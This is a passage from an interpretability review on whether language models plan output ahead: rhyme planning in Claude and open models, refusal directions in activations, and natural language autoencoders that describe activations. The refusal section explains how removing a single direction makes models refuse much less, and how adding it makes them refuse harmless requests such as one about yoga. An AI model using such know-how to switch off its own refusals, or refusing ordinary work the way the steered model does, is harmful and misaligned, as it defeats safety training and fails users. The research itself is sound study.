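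The test was easier than it sounds because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they gave the second run the real tokens in between. A model needs little other information to predict "York" after "New". The baseline, a table of token pairs, only partly accounts for this, because GPT-J predicts tokens much better than such a table does.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the whole reply better than chance: its length, the number of steps in a solution, which animal a story would introduce, which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself, whether its answers would be correct, and whether its verdicts on factual claims would be correct. This held in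 four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on prompts from other datasets. When asked to estimate the length of their own replies, the models did much worse than the probes, so they would have failed the access criterion here.

A probe that predicts features of a reply better than chance hasn't necessarily found a plan, because it may only be picking up facts about the question. For example, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" tends to get a longer reply than a request for a date, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer.

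*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. Probes predicted which of four animals would appear with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama 3 8B, much as Dong and colleagues had found. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. That position held what *Where's the Plan?* calls a planning-compatible representation, but it was not a causally active planning site. The choice could still have depended on other positions in the prompt, which the researchers didn't alter. However, the stories showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

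Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph from the activations at the break before it. They worked with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and used two methods. One copied the activations into a run of the same model with no other context and let it write. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate decoder could turn into text. They then scored how similar each recovered paragraph was to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match:

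| What the paragraph came from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| Copied activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The activations therefore carried roughly as much information as the first five tokens, most of it about the subject. The linear map produced a paragraph in at least a related field 76% of the time, compared with 4% for the baseline with no information, but only 3% of its paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the real one. Copying the activations matched the subject less often (43%) but the details more often (15%). Later methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description, are meant to recover more.

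Pochinkov and colleagues also found that in Gemma 2 9B, text recovered from just before a paragraph break had little to do with the next paragraph's topic (a similarity of 0.12), while text recovered from the break itself was closer to it (0.48). The model seems to turn to the next paragraph only when it reaches the break. In a related experiment, the prompt asked for fifty words on cleaning a house and then fifty on either monster trucks or kidney disease. Because this prompt names the topic, the state at the break may be little more than the user's instruction, which the model retrieves when needed.

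A sentence's topic and length don't determine its content. The receptionist's sentence was about an appointment and had fifteen words, but a sentence telling the patient that his appointment had been cancelled could have the same topic and length. The multiple-choice probe comes closer because each answer makes a different claim, but it can't distinguish a model that intends to state the right answer from one that has only worked it out. Rhyming verse is a better test because the first line narrows down the last word of the second without fixing it, and a poet who chooses that word early can write the rest of the line to suit it.

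## Does a model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first and make sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, although they had expected it to improvise them.

Researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Using greedy decoding, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when "rabbit" first influenced this line.

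### Tracing a word back through the model

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to a particular output and how strongly each affected the others. Each layer of the model has an attention part and a set of neurons, small units that the researchers consider hard to interpret because one neuron often does several unrelated jobs. They therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what Claude's neurons add to the residual stream. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and the researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

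For a given prompt, they substitute these features for the neurons, keep the attention pattern that Claude itself used, and add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from Claude's. Once the attention pattern and the corrections are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the same method with a simpler transcoder, describes a calculation that amounts to

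$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot g_t).$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature $s$ is, $d_s$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $g_t$ is how sensitive the later feature $t$ is to a change in that stream. Lindsey and colleagues started from the output "rabbit", worked backwards through layers and positions, dropped the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

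The resulting graph can be wrong about Claude. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and the graph doesn't show why attention went where it did. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

The graph led back to the newline token, which ends the first line and is the last token Claude processes before it starts the second. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features helped produce the word.

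"Rabbit" isn't in the first line, so these features did more than record what Claude had read. But a carrot can make anyone think of rabbits, so their activity alone doesn't show that Claude was going to write the word. The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected a "green" feature, which they had found in another poem, Claude could end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. (A later experiment turned "rabbit" into "mouse" by editing a written description of an activation.)

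Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". This changed the last word only when they intervened at the newline. If the "green" feature had simply made "green" more likely to come next, injecting it should have worked best just before the end of the line.

The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This shows that Claude can usually write towards an injected word, but not how often it picks a word in advance by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

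Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strongly they steered, or how often the lines would have ended in the injected words without steering. The missing baseline probably matters little, since few poems end in "rabbit". The missing steering strength is more serious, given the worry about unnaturally strong steering. Jacopin also found that the effect depends heavily on which feature is injected. In one small model, replacing one injected feature with another raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times.

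It is also unclear whether Claude had settled on "rabbit" at the newline, since "habit" was active there too. On Bratman's account, an intention rules out the alternatives, so two rhymes that are active together look more like options than a settled plan. Claude may have settled on one only as it wrote words that suited that rhyme.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Claude's activations are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* covers 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It replaces the transcoder with a much simpler tool. To move a poem from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, the researchers average a model's activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and steer with the difference:

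$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}).$$

They add $v$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

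*What's the plan?* counts both results as forward planning and concludes that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. The result at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because the activation at "wing" has to encode the sound of "wing", and changing it may be like making the model misread the word. A model that did not choose a rhyme until it had to write one could then rhyme with the wrong sound too. The researchers may have meant to change the model's plan, which corresponds to the shopping list in Anscombe's example, but instead changed its record of a word already in the text, which corresponds to the detective's record of what was in the basket.

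The newline is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. *Where's the Plan?* tested it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took pairs of poems whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the activations at one token of the first poem with those from the second. The table gives the share of 100 completions that switched to the second poem's rhyme when the activations were replaced in every layer at once.

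| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The rhyme can be read at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but changing it there has almost no effect. When the rhyme is needed, those models read it from the last word of the first line. Gemma 3 27B copies the rhyme to the newline and reads it from there. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the influence of the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while that of the newline rose to a peak of 63%. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and its plausible range is 48% to 78%. Most of the transfer went through five attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Changing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the newline switched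 the rhyme in 57% of completions.

Small models show even less sign of using the newline. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma 2 2B improvises on the same poem task where Claude planned, although it sometimes plans when writing code. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported replicating Anthropic's result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note narrowing the claim, saying that the intervention had worked only at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the newline.

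In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin steered three models of up to 2.6 billion parameters at the newline and had them write the whole next line. Injecting "around" into Gemma 2 2B made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the lines didn't switch to rhyming with it. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", in a poem that already required a rhyme with "about". Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the newline with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

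### Why the results differ

Size explains only part of this. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model in these tests, barely uses the newline, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B does use it. Something in how Google designed or trained certain Gemma models presumably matters, but nobody has identified it.

The choice of method seems to matter less. *Where's the Plan?* repeated its test with the steering method from *What's the plan?* and again found that Gemma 3 27B used the newline and that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B didn't. The comparison with Claude is less certain. At the newline, Lindsey and colleagues changed features for rhymes as well as for words, but when they compared the newline with other tokens, they changed only the features for "rabbit", "habit" and "green". That comparison didn't replace the sound of "grab it" at the end of the first line, so Claude may also look back to that sound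 while it writes. Gemma 3 27B does something like this. When *Where's the Plan?* blocked attention to either the last word or the newline, the model could still plan its rhymes, and it failed only when both were blocked.

The models may also differ in what they represent at the newline. Claude had features for particular words. *What's the plan?* also tried to steer Gemma models towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". Steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, so it had less effect than steering from one rhyme to another. These models seem to choose a sound more than a word. Hundreds of unrelated lines could rhyme with "fright", so requiring that rhyme is much further from an intention for a sentence than requiring the line to end in "rabbit".

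### Does the line lead up to its last word?

To test whether the planned word guides the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the newline were also active in this graph, and they promoted features that respond to comparisons, which in turn favoured "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed Claude's continuation to one that suited "habit". This backward planning is the clearest evidence of the guidance criterion in any of the poems, but it covers only part of the line because both versions begin with "His hunger was".

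*What's the plan?* tests guidance on a larger scale. The researchers ask a model to finish the second line of a couplet it wrote earlier, with the first line and the last word removed. For example, the model sees "And stood for years, enduring every" without the final "trick" or the first line, which ended in "brick". If the model had written towards the rhyme, "enduring every" should make an "-ick" word more likely even without "brick". All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a different rhyme scored about as well for that rhyme. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

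A shared subject could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the dark, and a second line about the dark may well end in "light" without any planning. The steering results weaken this objection, since the first lines stayed the same. But the steering direction comes from averages over many lines, and lines that end in "-ight" probably share subject matter as well as a sound.

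*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reaches a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. When the researchers steered it towards a different rhyme, it switched to that rhyme about 40% of the time, so they accept that it plans forward. They then tested whether the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. Steering had changed words in the middle of the line, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so those changes hadn't made it easier to reach.

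Both papers tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. A better explanation is that they measured different things. *What's the plan?* hides the first line, so only the words of the second line can indicate the rhyme, and the test can detect even slight preparation for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the first line and the steering in place. With both present, a model may be able to produce a rhyme after almost any line, even one that hasn't prepared for it. The two results are compatible if Qwen-3's lines prepare slightly for the rhyme but the model could rhyme without that preparation.

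Other findings suggest that the preparation happens late. In Qwen-3, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend to the first line for its rhyme. When the researchers activated these features early, the larger models rhymed more than two words too soon. When they suppressed them, the models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously got right. *What's the plan?* found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four examples. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect word choice mostly near the end of the second.

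Qwen-3 14B sometimes prepares for a particular word shortly before writing it, for example by activating a "night" feature before writing "in the night". When the researchers steered with such features in ordinary stories, the model managed to produce the word, stay coherent and adapt the preceding words to fit it in at most 10% of cases.

### Planning an answer

Rhyme is an unusual demand, and a model might plan for it without planning anything else, so *What's the plan?* also tested short answers. A model asked "What large mammal is endangered?" might reply "an elephant" or "a whale", and it has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Steering the model towards "whale" at the end of the question made "a" more common and "an" less common. Similar pairs of nouns gave the same pattern in all 23 models.

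*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that Qwen-3 models with fewer than 2 billion parameters always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where "accountant" was to follow. This is compatible with the earlier result, which measured only whether steering shifted the proportions. Steering can shift them even in a model that doesn't reliably choose the right article.

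An "accountant" feature might also favour "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers strengthened the features for the coming noun while holding all other features fixed. This affected the choice between "a" and "an" much less than when the other features could change, so most of the effect goes through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an". This looks like a small case of backward planning, though only one word ahead.

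In one test, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost. The model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The verb alone could not have caused the wrong number, because when the researchers wrote "is" themselves and didn't steer, the model never answered "1". The steering must have changed something about the answer before the model wrote the verb. But this was the method's best case, and across the test questions, steering turned a 3 into a 1 only about 9% of the time.

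In these examples the planned word is almost the whole message. Answering "an elephant" means saying that elephants are endangered, so planning that word is closer to a sentence-level intention than planning a rhyme is. But steering can't distinguish knowing the answer from intending to give it any better than the multiple-choice probe could. The replies are also so short that a plan would have few other words to guide.

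### What a last word leaves open

A planned rhyme can meet several of the six criteria. In Claude, the "rabbit" features were active before the line began, and they affected both how it ended and at least some of the words leading up to the rhyme. It is less clear whether a planned rhyme meets the separateness criterion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that such features seem simply to represent the word, and are not specific to planning. The "green" feature, for instance, also responds when Claude reads about something green. Whether a feature is part of a plan depends on where it is active and how the rest of the model uses it.

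The scope criterion is the main difficulty. A line that ends in "rabbit" could compare the man's hunger to a rabbit's, say that he gave the carrot to his rabbit, or deny that he had ever owned one. These lines make different claims with the same last word. Changing the last word can also leave the claim unchanged. The receptionist could have told the patient "at ten on Friday" instead of "Friday at ten."

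The experiment on "like" suggests that in this line the content followed from the word. In Lindsey and colleagues' account, "rabbit" came first and led Claude to a comparison. They did not find that Claude first set out to compare the man to a hungry animal and then chose a rabbit. This order is easier to see with injected words. After the first line "There once was a bot named Claude", injecting "green" led Claude to write "who tried to be helpful and green". Claude had no apparent reason to call the bot green, but it had to end on that word, so it found a sentence that could. This resembles Dennett's suggestion that a handy phrase can strengthen an aim, and human poets presumably also let a rhyme shape what they say.

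Claude may also have had a broader idea of the line at the newline, such as that it should be about hunger. An attribution graph that starts from "rabbit" would be a poor way to find such an idea, because it shows what contributed to that one word. The hurried speakers in Ferreira and Swets's experiment knew they would state a sum before they knew the number that would end the sentence. Claude's case was nearly the opposite, since it had a likely last word before it wrote the line, but the rhyme experiments leave open whether it had any idea what the line would say.

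## Is a refusal decided before its first word?

A refusal is a better candidate for a sentence-level intention than a rhyme planned at the line break. The planned rhyme leaves open what the line will say, whereas someone who has decided to refuse knows what the reply has to do, even if they haven't chosen any of its words. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals often contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Researchers can therefore easily sort refusals from answers and look for what comes before a refusal.

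### A direction for refusing

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined each model's activations at the few tokens that chat software inserts between a user's request and the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in the activations there must come from the text before them. For each model, the researchers found a single direction in these activations that separated harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, from harmless ones, which they nearly always accepted.

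When the researchers added this direction to a model's activations, the model also refused harmless requests. Asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Google's Gemma 7B normally began with flexibility and strength. With the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Models refuse much less when this direction is missing.

The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects whether a model refuses, but weaker evidence about when the refusal is decided. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at every token, including those of the reply, so the result doesn't show that adding it only before the first word would have been enough. It's also unclear whether the direction made Gemma decline the yoga request and then write an excuse, or made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous and decline for that reason. The harmful requests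 were also the ones that were refused, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply. They focused on cases where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last token before the reply they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations at the first position seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model is about to refuse.

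Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction from each position and used it to steer models. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

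This resembles the difference between a belief and a decision. Suppose a pharmacist's employer tells her to refuse all sales after six o'clock. She turns away a customer who wants aspirin without coming to think that aspirin is dangerous. But if she learned that a batch was contaminated, she would refuse to sell it. Changing her belief about the product changes her decision, but not necessarily the reverse. In Anscombe's terms, the judgement of harm belongs on the detective's list and the refusal on the shopper's. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar order in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Features for particular dangers tend to activate features for harmful requests in general, which activate refusal features deeper in the model.

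Half of Zhao and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model set on refusing should have declined to answer the question about harm instead of answering "No". One of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by directly promoting words the model uses to refuse. "No" is one of those words, so if the direction promotes it, the model would have answered "No" whether or not it judged the request harmful. The answer is therefore little evidence of whether its judgement had changed. The objection doesn't apply to the other half, because a direction that merely promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly".

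*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives some further evidence for the shallow reading. It examines a related direction in Qwen3-1.7B, for cases where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. The ten tokens this direction favours most are all versions of "as", a common first word in that model's refusals. The paper concludes that the direction represents a commitment to an opening word, not the model's knowledge of its own ignorance. However, the direction comes from a late layer, where the model is about to turn its activations into scores for the next token. A more general state in an earlier layer might look like an opening word by the time it reached that late layer.

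*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the activation directions for refusal and moral judgement, both taken from the same token just before the reply. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and a less clear-cut 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B. Chance alone could easily produce a higher similarity than any of these at that token, where activations vary in only about 8 to 15 independent ways.

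Two directions can be far apart even if the model computes both from the same information, so Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of OLMo's activations between 42 pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Swapping only the part that carried moral content produced 66% of the full effect on the model's judgement but 24% of the full effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals apparently depended on a narrower signal that a request was harmful. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals drew on moral content about as much as its judgements did. How much judgement and refusal rely on the same information therefore seems to depend on the model.

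Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that once a reply has started, a model may also represent the text it is writing as harmful and still not refuse.

### One decision or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is a single direction. They ran an automated search in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that make a refusal more likely the more strongly one adds them, and found many. Some form a cone, which means that if $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions that each produce refusals, so does every mixture

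$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

as long as at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They also looked for directions that are independent, in the sense that intervening on one doesn't affect how the model represents the other. Being perpendicular doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can mix two directions that started out separate. Several directions passed this stricter test, and Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that more than one mechanism produces refusals. That may be right, but their search selected directions for what they can make a model do. A model might respond to a direction that it seldom uses when it refuses by itself.

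Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied 11 categories of reasons a model can have for not doing what a user asks. For example, a request may be dangerous, be too vague, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a human being. They computed a direction for each category in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

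Despite these differences, steering with almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 requests, half of which deserved a refusal. They chose the requests so that, without steering, the models refused 50% of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% of the requests that deserved one and 93% of those that didn't. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers also broke the activations down into features and found a small core that most categories share, along with many features specific to one style or subject.

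They describe the directions as one shared control over whether the model refuses, with differences in how it refuses. This is a reasonable summary of the Gemma results, although steering strong enough to push every rate close to 100% would hide most differences between directions. Results for the other models were less uniform. In Qwen 7B, the direction from incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%, so it had almost no effect on whether the model refused.

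If the account is broadly right, a shared component could explain why a single direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues, who used only harmful requests, and the specific features could explain why other researchers keep finding more directions. The specific features are more interesting here because "I can't taste food" and "that would be illegal" both turn down a request but make different claims. A state that includes the grounds for refusing is therefore closer to a message than one that includes only the refusal.

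### When the outcome is settled

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning must decide whether to refuse before its first token, because "Sorry" already begins a refusal and "Sure" already begins an answer. This claim is too strong for borderline requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 replies to each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests didn't always get the same type of reply (a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer).

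For those requests, the activations before the reply set the probability of a refusal, and the random sampling of tokens determined whether the model refused. A model with a 70% chance of refusing leans toward refusal but hasn't settled on it, and Bratman thinks the function of an intention is to settle what to do. Most requests did get a consistent type of reply, though. The least stable were about copyrighted text, where it is often unclear what a model should do. For 89% of these, no single type of reply made up at least 80% of the samples, while this was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

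Reasoning models have more time to settle on whether to refuse, because they write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four of these models produce five chains of reasoning for each request and five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than replies to the same request in general, which suggests that the models had not already decided before they began reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost entirely determined whether the model refused.

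The researchers then looked at requests where the outcome depended especially on the reasoning. GPT-OSS moved towards an outcome gradually. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often settled on one after a single sentence, and opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. The smaller model seems to be continuing certain phrases in their usual way more than weighing up the request.

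*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found earlier commitment in a similar study of whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases, probes predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often supported the new choice instead of arguing against it. Gemma's warning about yoga may have arisen in the same way.

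These findings are compatible if a model often has an early leaning that its reasoning can strengthen or overturn. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, GPT-OSS refused all seven harmless requests tested when its reasoning began with text arguing that they were harmful. A leaning can also disappear late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models with poor safety records in which a probe detects what the paper calls a "refusal intention" throughout the reasoning, until it drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. So a probe that detects a refusal early may not have found the state that determines the reply.

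### Changing course at the end of a sentence

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began answering a dangerous request, finished a sentence, then started the next one with "However" and declined to continue. Their attribution graph showed features for harmful requests combining with features for the start of a new sentence to promote "However". The harmful-request features were responding to words Claude had written earlier in the reply.

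Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been ready to refuse earlier but did so only when it began a new sentence. If so, sentence boundaries matter to some extent in how the model produces text, since it completes a sentence before switching to a refusal. The speakers in Levelt's study of self-repair, by contrast, usually broke off at once instead of finishing the sentence.

Grammar is a simpler explanation. Edited text seldom breaks off mid-sentence, so a model trained on a lot of it will tend to finish a sentence whatever else it represents. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held attention fixed, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly with a sentence beginning "I". Those features therefore affected the refusal's wording. They may also have affected whether Claude refused at all, but that depended on changes in attention, which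 an attribution graph can't explain.

Claude could also have changed course before the end of the sentence. At one earlier point, it had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and then refusing, and at another, about 30% of its possible continuations avoided giving the answer in some way. After that, it was very likely to carry on until it reached a comma or the end of the sentence. A change of course probably became easy to write at the full stop, but Claude may have been moving towards one for some time. One example is not enough to conclude that models make decisions sentence by sentence.

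### A decision about the kind of reply

Researchers can detect a coming refusal before the reply begins, at least for requests that a model refuses consistently, so the evidence on timing is good. The evidence for a causal role is stronger, because several groups have produced refusals by steering different models. Separateness is harder to judge. The harmfulness direction seems to represent something other than refusing, so a refusal is not just the model's information about the request. But if the refusal direction only promotes words like "Sorry", it may not be distinct from the start of the reply.

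The same doubt applies to whether a decision to refuse guides the whole sentence. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", those words make it clear what should come next, and the model could finish the sentence without using any earlier state. To show that the decision guides the whole sentence, researchers would have to change the decision after those opening words and see whether the rest of the sentence changed.

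Refusal has the opposite weakness in scope to rhyme. The state behind a refusal concerns the whole reply, but mostly determines what type of reply the model will give. Levelt's college applicant was at about this stage when he had decided to admit his ignorance but hadn't yet chosen what to say.

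## Can a model's internal state be translated into a sentence?

A probe can only detect what researchers trained it to detect. A probe for upcoming refusals can't show that the model is about to decline because it has no sense of taste, unless researchers included that reason in its training. In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that has no fixed list of answers and instead turns one activation from a model into a short English description of it. The public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". If the translation were reliable, researchers could use the activation just before a reply to read what the reply was going to say.

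### From an activation to text and back

The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, both made from copies of the model being studied. These two models, the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor, together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

The researchers first run the original model on a text and save the activation $h$ at one token. For the Claude models, they usually took it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers insert $h$ into the prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer never sees the original text. It writes four or five short snippets, $z$, and the reconstructor has to produce an activation $\hat{h}(z)$ from those snippets alone. Training tries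 to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The training is indirect because nobody has a correct English description of an activation to compare with the verbalizer's output.

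They measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the reconstructions}}{\text{average error of guessing the mean}}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that for both gives a squared error of 0.5 each time. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

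An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with a "warm start". They show Claude Opus 4.5 the beginnings of many texts and ask which four or five features matter most for predicting what comes next, focusing on what a model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude has no access to the activations, so it guesses from the text. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

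### Where the sentences come from

The verbalizer writes sentences about any activation it receives, so its output isn't evidence that the activation contained a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions improved, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't require readable English. The descriptions stay readable because of the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from what the verbalizer learned during it.

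The researchers also shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did only slightly worse. This suggests that the two models weren't passing information through a secret code in the wording, and that the particular English sentences matter little.

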